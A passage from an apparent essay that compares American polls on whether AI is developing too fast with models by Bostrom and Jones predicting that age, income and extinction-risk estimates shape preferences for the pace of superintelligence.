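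Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people 60 or older. The models predict this difference because the young have more time to wait, but the young may also worry more about finding work. The models also imply that many older people should be impatient for AI, and the poll gives little sign of that. People aged 60 or older are about 30% of American adults. Even if everyone who answered "too slow" were in that group, only about a quarter of the group would have given that answer. But some of those who called the pace "about right" may want superintelligence soon and think it is already on the way.

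Labow doesn't break down the answers by income, but the same reasoning partly tests the prediction about income. If the poor wanted AI sooner, they should be more likely to call its progress too slow. But even if all of the "too slow" answers came from the poorest third of adults, about three-quarters of that third would have answered differently. So most poor Americans aren't calling for faster progress, though they may still be less worried than rich ones.

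Views on AI differ sharply by political party, although neither Jones nor Bostrom gives a reason why they should. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar split, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

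Fear of extinction probably doesn't explain most of the 64%. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. With safety progress of 10% a year and the actual death rate, an average person who cares only about living longer should want to wait only if the risk from AI is above about 6%. The survey answers date from 2022 to 2024, and people may be more worried now. The AP-NORC poll also suggests other reasons for wanting a slower pace. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

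The question about pace also didn't mention any benefits that people would give up by slowing down. Someone might call AI development too fast but change her mind if she thought her father would die because of a two-year delay. Others might become more cautious if the question mentioned a 10% chance of extinction.

Bostrom expects opinions to differ from the interests he models. People may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life after it would be, and an old woman may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchild. They may also misjudge their own interests, or say what they think sounds respectable. So the polls and the models can differ without either being wrong. But an elected government can't dismiss the 64% just because some of them may have misjudged their interests.
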